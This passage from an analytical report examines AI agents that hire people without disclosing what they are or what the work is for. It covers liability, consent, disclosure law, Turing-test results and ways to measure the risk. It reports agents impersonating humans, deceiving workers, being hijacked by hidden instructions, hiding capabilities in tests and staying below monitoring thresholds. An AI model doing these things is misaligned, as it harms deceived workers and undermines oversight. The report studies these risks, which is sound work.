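If the parcel smells of petrol, the probability of harm might rise to one in 50 and P × L to £400, so the courier ought to stop and check. Unlike strict liability, a duty of reasonable care depends on what she can notice.

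The deployer, the person or business that runs the agent, is the most natural party to hold liable, because it chose to use the agent, profits from it and can usually read its logs. Krook compares it to the keeper of a dangerous animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971, but he treats two different rules as one. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if it has always been gentle, while the keeper of a dog is generally liable under the Act only if he knew about the characteristic that made it dangerous. If Parliament treated agents like tigers, it wouldn't matter that a user couldn't foresee the pyramid scheme, but if it treated them like dogs, most of the gap would remain. The Act also provides only for compensation, so a blameless user would pay for the damage without becoming a criminal.

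Making it a crime to bypass safeguards would do less, because the law would mostly catch users who already wanted something forbidden, along with some researchers who had good reasons, as Krook acknowledges. It would not apply to the man who asked his agent to make him lots of money, because he bypassed no safeguards.

Developers can improve safeguards for every user at once, but they know little about any particular parcel. They could argue that a user who defeated the safeguards broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow that defence only for sophisticated attacks. He borrows an Australian approach called systems intentionality to prove fault in a company where no single employee intended the harm. Under this approach, a court infers the company's state of mind from its policies and processes. A developer that released an agent with hardly any testing could then count as reckless,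 even if no one at the company had decided to be reckless.

Some legislators have changed the rules on civil liability. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, including any fault the law requires. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without proof of negligence, but an AI agent that hires a courier for a criminal isn't necessarily defective.

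A marketplace could be liable if it failed to verify its customers or compare their orders. These checks would also burden ordinary customers, and some AI agents would move to sites that don't check or contact couriers directly.

None of these rules compensates the victim if the deployer has vanished and no marketplace was involved. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, has since the 1940s compensated people injured by uninsured drivers, and it now also covers people injured by drivers nobody can trace. Businesses that deploy AI agents could pay into a similar fund. It wouldn't punish whoever was responsible, but it would compensate the victim without making the courier liable merely because she was the only person the police could find.

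## Consent, disclosure and moral responsibility

A courier who has broken no law may still have a complaint against whoever used her. She might say the client deceived her about who was making the request, concealed the work's purpose, or exposed her to a risk she would have refused. Ordinary work also involves some of this, so each complaint needs to be compared with what couriers normally face.

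### Deception, concealment and risk

Deception undermines consent because people agree to a job as they understand it. The TaskRabbit worker agreed to help a customer called Mary Brown, who didn't exist. Yet people accept a good deal of deception about identity in business. Call-centre staff use invented names, and in the 1960s Disney bought land for its Florida resort through shell companies so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices.

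A false identity becomes a serious wrong when knowing the truth would have changed the person's decision. Many couriers wouldn't care whether a client was software as long as it paid. Some job applicants might care. Luna said it left out of its job listings that it was an AI because mentioning it would put good candidates off, so it can hardly claim that the fact doesn't matter to applicants.

Concealment of purpose is much more common. A factory worker who makes bolts rarely knows whether the bolts will go into prams or missile launchers. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, thousands of people ran machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb, and most didn't know it. If concealment alone were enough to wrong people, most large employers would be wronging their staff.

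Employees usually don't need the details because they know enough about their employer. The Oak Ridge workers knew they were helping their government fight a war and could form an opinion about that. A courier hired by an AI agent may not know whom she is working for. If the agent chose the purpose of the job, its owner may not know that purpose either. In that case no person concealed anything from her, and her complaint against the owner is that he let software hire people for purposes nobody had checked.

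The complaint about risk is the strongest, because ordinary employers are not generally allowed to hide dangers from their staff. Doctors who run a drug trial must explain the risks to the volunteers, and a driver carrying leaking drums of solvent has a similar claim to a warning. The risk can also be financial, as it was for the money mules who lost their bank accounts. A client can usually give a warning without revealing the purpose of the job, for example by telling the driver to wear gloves because the drums leak.

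### reCAPTCHA

In two well-documented cases, people helped develop software without knowing who or what their work was for. Human organisations ran both projects, so the cases provide evidence about concealed purposes but little about AI agents that pose as people.

Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to make use of the effort people put into CAPTCHAs. The university quoted his estimate that people solved at least 60 million a day at about ten seconds each, or more than 150,000 hours in total. *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes his team's system, which showed users scanned words from old books that text-recognition software had failed to read. By August 2008 users were transcribing the equivalent of 160 books a day, and most "do not realize they are doing valuable work", according to *Computer users are digitizing books quickly and accurately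 with Carnegie Mellon method* (2008), a university press release.

The university had announced the purpose publicly, but people filling in a form were unlikely to have read the announcement. After Google took over the service, the only explanation in one version of the prompt was that the step was "necessary to prevent automated signups".

In August 2014, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano typed two words to open a Gmail account. She later sued Google, alleging that the first word was a security check and the second was one Google wanted transcribed, in some cases for paying customers such as the New York Times. Judge Corley (2016) dismissed the claim in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google* because Rojas-Lozano hadn't alleged that she would have refused if she had known, and because Google's profit was not a loss to her. According to *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post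 on Eric Goldman's blog, when the judge asked whether Rojas-Lozano could allege that she would have refused, her lawyer hadn't discussed it with her. The judge thought such an allegation would defy common sense.

The judge was applying consumer law, but her question is also a good moral test, and most people would probably give up a few seconds for a free email account. But the test doesn't account for the total time when a company asks millions of people. By von Ahn's figures, the time spent on CAPTCHAs each day equalled a day's work by nearly 19,000 people, and a company would have had to pay them if it had hired them. Von Ahn could answer that people were losing most of that time anyway.

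The court order deals only with transcription. A Mondaq commentary says Google was also using the answers to teach its software to read, and Google's website for the service used to say that the answers helped build machine-learning datasets.

### Project Maven

The labellers on Project Maven had a stronger complaint. Maven was a Pentagon programme to develop AI that would help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a company later renamed Figure Eight. Its online workers marked buildings, trees and other objects to train Google's software to tell them apart.

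Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. He said most customers stayed anonymous. One former worker said people on the platform were usually told the purpose of a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but not which company would receive the data. Labellers who were told the purpose would have known they were training AI, but not that it was for a military customer.

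Google's own employees knew about the project, and AI Business (2019) reports that more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against it in April 2018. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the work. Pleskow, by contrast, said in September 2018 that he was unaware of any discontent among Figure Eight's workers.

The labellers' silence doesn't show that they consented. They had no obvious way to find out whether the images they had marked belonged to Maven. They also had little power to protest, because they were contractors in several countries, in an industry where some sites pay as little as $1 an hour. Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela and Russia, some of whom might have objected strongly to helping the American military, although The Intercept doesn't establish where the Maven labellers lived. The letter at Google is better evidence that people care whether their work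 has military uses. But Google's parent company employed about 85,000 people at the time, so most of those free to sign didn't, and nobody knows what share of the labellers would have refused.

### How far ignorance excuses

Whether somebody wronged the worker is a separate question from whether the worker did wrong. Moral blame, like criminal fault, depends heavily on what the person knew, though it doesn't follow the legal tests exactly.

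On the most common view, ignorance excuses a person if the ignorance was itself blameless. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with a treatment he would have known was dangerous if he had read his medical journals. He means well when he gives the treatment, and his fault is that he didn't read them earlier. By the same reasoning, a courier is to blame only if she ought to have asked a question and didn't. One sealed parcel gives her no reason to ask, but the tenth delivery to an empty house probably does. However, an AI agent can answer her with a plausible lie, and if she can't check the answer, she is blameless again.

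In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz addresses a different excuse, that one person's part was too small to matter. Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one crew. Kutz argues that each airman is still accountable, because he intentionally took part in what they did together. Without some such principle, a large enough group could do anything and leave nobody accountable, though the principle seems harsh on someone whose absence would have changed nothing. Kutz's argument depends on an intention to take part, so it doesn't apply to a driver who only means to deliver a parcel.

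The next table applies these views to the four kinds of participant from the beginning of the report, assuming that each project turns out to be seriously wrong.

| Participant | Does ignorance excuse them? | Are they at fault for not asking? | Are they accountable on Kutz's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant who knows that an AI is in charge and that the goods are stolen | No | They already know | Yes, however few shelves they stock |
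| Cyclist who knows that an AI wants a photograph, but not why | Yes | If something looked wrong | Not for the hidden plan |
| Caterer who thinks "Sam" is human and knows that the meeting is to plan a fraud | No | She already knows | Yes, if she means to help |
| Driver who knows neither who is asking nor why | Yes | If something looked wrong | No |

When people are excused for their part, it is nearly always because they didn't know the purpose of the work. The caterer can't defend herself by saying she thought Sam was a human fraudster. People who weren't told that an AI directs the work have grounds for complaint, but this seldom excuses what they did. Knowing that the client is software can still matter indirectly, because it gives someone reason to wonder whether any person has checked the job. The cyclist therefore has slightly more reason to ask questions than the driver.

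If none of the workers is individually to blame, they may not be responsible as a group either. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, attributes to the philosopher Virginia Held the view that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible, while a group with a way of making decisions can. Ten strangers hired for separate errands look like a random collection. The software makes the project's decisions, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding conditions for moral agency.

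Held thought, however, that strangers on a train who watch one passenger attack another can be responsible together for failing to act, if it is obvious what they should do. Drivers who meet at a yard full of leaking drums might be in that position, unlike drivers who never meet.

A person who causes harm without being at fault may still regret it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that a bystander wouldn't. A courier who finds out that her parcel contained poison is likely to feel the same regret, and whoever sent her is responsible for that regret as well as for any harm the poison does.

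### The moral crumple zone

Other people may blame the worker anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

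In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber criminally but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had given her the job of sitting for hours in a car that mostly drove itself while staying ready to take over within seconds. Elish's idea explains why blame concentrates on someone in that position, and it still applies when the person, like Vasquez, deserves some of the blame.

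Elish's idea fits the manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day, and a safety rule that creates such a job may mainly provide someone to blame. It also fits the nominee director who signs what a system decides. It fits a courier less exactly, because Elish's operators knew they were working with an automated system and could sometimes intervene, while the courier may not know that a system is involved. Even so, she may be the only person the security camera records.

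### Whether people can tell

If workers could easily recognise an AI, it would matter less that nobody told them. The best evidence comes from the Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and must say which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

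Each interrogator chatted with both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The test included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

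| System | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Interrogators guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They did worse than that against GPT-4.5 with its persona, and they could not identify the newer GPT-5 even when given three times as long. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few people would do either when talking to a prospective employer.

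The interrogators also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. A worker usually has one conversation, no warning, and a job to think about, so workers may well be worse at spotting a machine. But the models passed reliably only with a persona, so someone had to set them up to seem human. A worker hired for weeks also gets far more than 15 minutes of evidence.

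Other text experiments had less extreme results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous three-minute group chats of four, and found that people still sometimes mistook models for humans. They also cite an online game with more than 1.5 million users, who recognised bots 60% of the time.

AI speech was still easier to detect in 2025. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues collected 2,968 judgements of recorded conversations from 397 people. Listeners mistook the nine speech systems for humans only 7% to 31% of the time. Those most familiar with AI were right in 78.8% of cases, and those least familiar in 64.2%. Most recordings lasted under a minute, and developers have since released better systems, so these figures are not a reliable guide for workers now.

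Even people who are good at recognising AI voices mistake some humans for machines. Li and colleagues' listeners took real English speakers for machines 13% of the time. Suppose one caller in ten is an AI, and a worker recognises 80% of the AIs but also mistakes 13% of the humans for machines. Out of 1,000 callers, she would correctly suspect 80 machines and wrongly suspect 117 people. If she hung up on everyone she suspected, most of the jobs she lost would be from human clients.

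### What the law makes clients disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The notice must come by the first interaction, so disclosing only when asked isn't enough. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and providers that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

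Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left this duty in place. They gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027. From then on, organisations that use such a system to make decisions about job applicants will have to tell the applicants they are using it.

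Article 50 makes the provider responsible for designing the notice. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, so a customer who later instructs the system to call itself Sam may not have broken this part of the article.

American states have passed narrower laws, and several were written with customers in mind:

| State | In force since | What it requires |
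|---|---|---|
| California | 2019 | No use of an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to promote a sale or influence a vote |
| Utah | 2024 | Businesses must disclose an AI when a consumer clearly asks |
| Maine | 2025 | Businesses must not let a chatbot mislead consumers into thinking it is human |
| Illinois | 2026 | Employers must tell staff and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring |

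A courier who takes a job from an AI agent is selling her work, so she isn't obviously a consumer. She could argue that the job was a sale of services under California's law, but would have to show that someone intended to mislead her. The Illinois law is closer to her situation, but it is about employment, so it may not cover a single errand by a self-employed person.

### Telling people what the task is for

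Even if everyone complied with these laws, the cyclist would learn nothing new. He already knows that an AI wants the photograph, but he doesn't know why. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* lists this among the advantages that RentAHuman offers an attacker, because workers see a description of the task but not its purpose.

Juliet Schor, a sociologist, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. Extending that right to every errand would harm some of the people who hire others. The landowners who sold to Disney would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. A woman who hires a van to leave a violent partner has good reason not to explain the trip to the driver, and someone who sends for a prescription shouldn't have to name the illness.

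A labour marketplace could adopt a compromise like the one in American rules on dangerous chemicals. Under those rules, a manufacturer may keep an ingredient's identity secret, but must tell workers what harm it can do and how to protect themselves, and must reveal the ingredient to a doctor who needs it in an emergency. Similarly, the marketplace could require clients to warn workers of any danger and to state the general purpose of the work, such as military, political or medical, while it kept the details confidential unless an investigator had good reason to see them. Figure Eight could have told its workers that a task was for a military customer without naming Google, and those who objected could have chosen another task.

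Broad categories would be too vague for some people and too revealing for some clients. The woman with the van could choose "personal", and a burglar could choose it too. A client could still lie, and an agent could still give a false account of its plan. But the rule would at least require the client to put a reason in writing. A courier who relied on that reason would have something to show the police, and an honest owner would have to find out what his agent was hiring people to do.

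## Why the risk is hard to measure

No one has reliably counted the people who have worked for an AI agent without knowing it, or the harmful projects they have helped. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls the hiring of people by AI agents under-researched. More research would help, but the usual ways of studying AI systems and online markets each miss part of such a project.

### Tests of a model by itself

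Developers commonly test a model by giving it a task, some software tools and a limit on time or money. If the task requires opening a door, the model fails or the testers leave that task out. With $200 and an account on a labour marketplace, the same model might pass by hiring someone to open the door. It could also rely on a person's senses. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical agent that asks a courier whether some food smells bad before she delivers it.

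Zhu and Cai argue that researchers should test the whole configured system, because changing the commands available to a model can change its results even if the model stays the same. Giving a model an account for hiring people is one such change, so a test that omits the account could make the model look less dangerous than it is. But a test without real people can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that writes an excellent plan may be unable to get anyone to follow it.

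Even a good test has limits. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it in real conditions. A single success proves the capability, but even repeated failures don't rule it out, especially if the agent has a reason to hide what it can do. Tests also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes a test against a handful of rivals but has to compete with dozens six months later. Labour marketplaces can change as fast. RentAHuman's own count of its workers rose almost tenfold in 2026.

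### Harmless tasks and scattered records

Suppose an agent pays three strangers to photograph a loading bay, ask a guard when the building closes, and hire a van. A removals firm or a burglar might want all three done. A researcher who reads the listings one at a time will correctly class each as harmless but miss any harm that comes from combining them.

The coders in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* judged each bounty separately and counted it as irrelevant to security when they couldn't agree. This rule lowers the count of security-relevant bounties, but the coders also included errands that were probably innocent, which raises it. It isn't clear which error was larger.

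The measured risk also depends on what researchers count. If ten of a marketplace's 1,000 listings belong to one harmful project, a researcher could count the harm as 1% of tasks or as a single project. If all ten listings look ordinary, the researcher will report zero.

Connecting the evidence requires records from different organisations. In the invented solvent scheme, the marketplace would have the ten listings, a bank the payments, the landlord the lease, and the factory owner the agent's logs. The model's developer might have its instructions, and only the drivers would know how the yard smelled. The marketplace identifies its customer by a username and the bank uses an account number, but an agent has no legal identity that would link the two. Banks and employers also owe their customers and staff confidentiality, so they can't simply pool their records.

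Reid and colleagues note that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them. The operator of a single platform can see all the traffic on it, but on the open internet no operator stands between the parties, so nobody can see the pattern. Police can order each organisation to hand over its records, but first they need a reason to investigate and some idea of whom to ask.

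### Participants who have nothing to report

Researchers often measure hidden crime by surveying victims, because many never go to the police. That works for burglary, since people know when they have been burgled. But a driver who unknowingly moved a sealed parcel for an AI agent will tell a survey, in good faith, that he has never worked for one.

An unknowing participant appears in the figures only after learning the truth and telling somebody. If 5% learn it and half of those report it, ten reports represent 400 cases. If 20% learn it and half still report it, ten reports represent only 100. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the real ones, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate the number of cases.

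The cases that do surface are also unusual. Some of the British money mules carried on until their bank or the police stepped in. If participants in AI-directed projects find out in the same way, the reported cases will mostly be those that went wrong, and AI-directed work will look more harmful than it is. Some reports will also be mistaken, because people who try to recognise an AI suspect some humans of being AIs.

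### An AI, or a person with a script

When a bounty arrives through a software channel, the marketplace can't easily tell whether an AI agent decided to post it. The best evidence on this problem comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days of activity by 175,036 accounts but could not determine whether a given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by a person.

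Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate them by their timing. Agents on the software that powers Moltbook wake on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, and a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take a few minutes, scores close to zero. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as influenced by people:

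| Li's classification | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Influenced by people | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li supports the method with a natural experiment. After a security breach, Moltbook shut down for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, far above their usual share. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly may still let it write its own posts. Li also found that irregular timing was not significantly associated with promotional content or with the type of owner. Li concludes that these signs capture different kinds of human influence, but timing may just not be a very good measure of human influence.

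The method would work less well on a labour marketplace. An agent that hires people only when a job needs them would post at irregular times and so look human-operated, while a simple script on a timer would look autonomous even with no AI involved. Li also needed at least five posts from each account, but on RentAHuman in February, 28 accounts had posted the 99 software bounties, an average of three or four each.

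Even a perfect test of who wrote a post would not show who chose its purpose. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which Moltbook owners set out their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can write a harmful aim into those files and never touch the agent again. Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish a person automating a scheme, an agent going beyond what its owner wanted, and an agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions. All three could produce the same bounty. An investigator would need the agent's instructions and logs to tell them apart, and the marketplace may never have received those.

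### What finding nothing is worth

Mehta and Deshkumar found no bounty from a hijacked agent among their 303. Suppose for the moment that they had drawn the 303 at random from a very large number of tasks, and that they would have recognised any such bounty. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

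| Random sample with no cases | Highest compatible rate | Cases per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 303 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 981 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A search of 303 tasks could therefore find no cases even if about 1,000 existed in every 100,000 tasks. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

The upper limit rises if researchers would miss some cases. If they recognised only one in ten, the limit for 303 tasks would be about 10%. Even one in ten may be optimistic for hijacked agents, because a hijacked agent's bounty can be worded exactly like one its owner intended. The limit also rises if a few customers post most of the tasks. If researchers found no hijacked agents among 28 randomly chosen accounts, the true rate could still be about 10% of accounts.

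The real sample doesn't support any of these limits because it wasn't random. Mehta and Deshkumar call it a convenience sample. It left out hidden and deleted bounties, as well as bookings that agents made directly from people's profiles. If the worst customers always booked directly, a researcher could read every public bounty without finding any of their requests.

Finding nothing is some evidence that a harm isn't occurring, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to detect the harm. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a harm is occurring, and a search would detect it half the time if it were, finding nothing should lower their estimate to 33%. If the search would detect it only 2% of the time, their estimate should fall only to 49.5%. A public audit could have close to a 50% chance of detecting open requests to create accounts in bulk, but its chance of detecting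 a project split into ordinary errands is probably nearer 2%.

### What adding a person does to performance

Experiments on people working with AI suggest that adding a person's abilities to the model's often gives a wrong estimate of what an AI agent could do with hired help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary, corrected slightly for small samples.

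| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

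The second row is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements in 2026 included the AI by itself, and results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The averages don't hold for every task. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a set of coding problems designed so that AI alone would nearly always fail, and professionals solved 17–20% of them alone and 30–33% with AI.

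*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

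So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Developers have since released stronger models, so the trial is better evidence of the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work than of how much AI can help now.

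Neither design tests people directed by an AI. In the trial, participants had the goal and chose when to consult a model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. An AI agent running a project would look for outside help, and could try to hire someone who already had the skill.

The 2026 meta-analysis included only experiments that measured how well the person did the task alone. A courier hired by an AI agent has no such score, because nobody asked her to run the project. The agent can't collect the parcel and the courier doesn't know the plan, so almost any success they had together would beat what either could do alone. The meta-analysis's average loss of 0.35 therefore doesn't show that hired people would hold an agent back.

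Two of the meta-analysis's secondary findings are more relevant here, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as hypotheses. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they would if an AI agent used a courier. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested a GPT-5 manager that assigned work to human and AI workers in 20 benchmark workflows. In workflows that required a lot of action, such as marketing campaigns, the manager achieved more by assigning every task at the start than by deciding step by step, partly because tasks given to human workers delayed everything that depended on them. This gives some support to the view that people slow projects down, but a planning benchmark provides little evidence of whether strangers would accept, question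 or refuse the work.

### Five ways to measure more

Researchers and governments could measure the risk in several ways, and some have begun. Each needs different data:

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that only a group has | Repeated tests of the group and of each member | The agents' various owners |
| Stable clusters of agents | Who sends messages and money to whom, over time | Platform operators, or nobody on the open internet |
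| Incident databases | Reports of harm and what caused it | Companies, police, victims and the press |
| Marketplace audits | Every task, including deleted and private ones, linked by account | The marketplace |
| Evaluations with a hiring budget | Agent logs, costs, and what the hired testers understood | The evaluator |

Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. But a group can appear to have a new ability through luck. If five agents each have a 60% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 99% of the time, so one agent's failure on a single attempt proves little. A group may also do better only because it uses more computing. Zhu and Cai cite comparisons using equal amounts of computing that cast doubt on some reported advantages of teams. A fair test would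 give a single agent as much computing as the whole group, and many attempts.

This measure has a further problem when a group includes people. Any group with a courier can collect a parcel, which none of its software members can do, so the measure would flag every errand. Yet a harmful project made of easy errands might involve no new ability, so the measure could miss it. The measure is much better suited to detecting whether a patchwork AGI is forming than whether somebody is misusing couriers.

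Tomašev and colleagues also propose mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable groups with heavy traffic between them, which they call "intelligence cores". Similar methods can catch crude coordination. On Moltbook, Li identified four accounts that had written 32% of all comments, with less than a second between their actions. But an ordinary payroll system would also form a stable cluster. A courier hired once would appear only as a single faint link, or not at all if the agent phoned her. Agents can also be copied or deleted, so one agent may look like several.

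An agent might also learn to keep its activity just below the level that triggers an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This makes the system harder to cheat, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works.

Incident databases take less work to compile because they rely on existing reports. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on Andon Market titled *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions in San Francisco*. The entry is based on three press articles from the same day, two of which have the same headline. Its AI-written summary states that Luna "autonomously runs store operations", but doesn't mention Andon Labs, which signed the lease and employed the staff. The entry has fields for the industry,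 the type of harm and the people affected, but none for who supplied legal capacity or whether the workers knew about the AI.

Those fields would be easy to add. It would be harder to find projects that stay hidden, which a database built from press reports will miss. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more harm, more reporters or a better search program. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations share incidents with one another. This would include cases the press never hears about, although companies have an obvious reason to leave out the embarrassing ones.

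A marketplace could improve on the public audits by drawing a random sample from all its records and letting independent researchers study it. The researchers could then use the rule of three properly and group tasks by customer. They could also contact workers to find out what they went on to do, which is missing from the existing data because YeckehZaare measured only what customers requested in listings.

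If harmful tasks are rare, false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose ten tasks in 100,000 belong to harmful projects, and a reviewer spots nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewer will flag about 1,009 tasks, only nine of them correctly. Counting every flagged task as harmful would put the rate at about 1%, roughly a hundred times too high. An audit can therefore exaggerate the risk as well as miss it, and researchers would need to investigate many of the flagged tasks before publishing a rate.

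The most direct test would give a model a budget and let it hire people who have agreed to be tested. *UpBench* (2025) describes a related proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. In a hiring test, the AI would also choose the people and give the instructions. ARC Evals' experiment with the TaskRabbit worker was a crude early version, except that the worker hadn't agreed to take part.

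The project could be harmless, such as getting a sealed box across a city and a form signed at the other end. Evaluators would compare three conditions: an agent without a budget, the same agent with one, and a person with the same budget. The difference between the first two would show what hired people add. The comparison with the person matters just as much because anyone can already hire a courier, and the new risk is only what the AI changes. Afterwards, the testers would say whether they had realised that an AI was in charge and what they thought the job was for.

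Asking testers for consent would affect the results, because they would have to know in advance that some jobs might hide their purpose. That could make them more suspicious than ordinary couriers, but they might also trust the organisation running the test and agree to things they would normally refuse. Samples would be small too, so even if none of 60 testers saw through a project, up to 5% of such people still might. Evaluators who told an agent to hire somebody would learn only whether it can. To learn whether it would hire people unprompted, they could give it the goal and the account without mentioning hiring.

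Hiring 60 testers would cost only $1,500 at $25 a job, the median price on RentAHuman in February. Most of the money would pay for staff to watch the agent and stop it from contacting anyone who hadn't agreed to take part.
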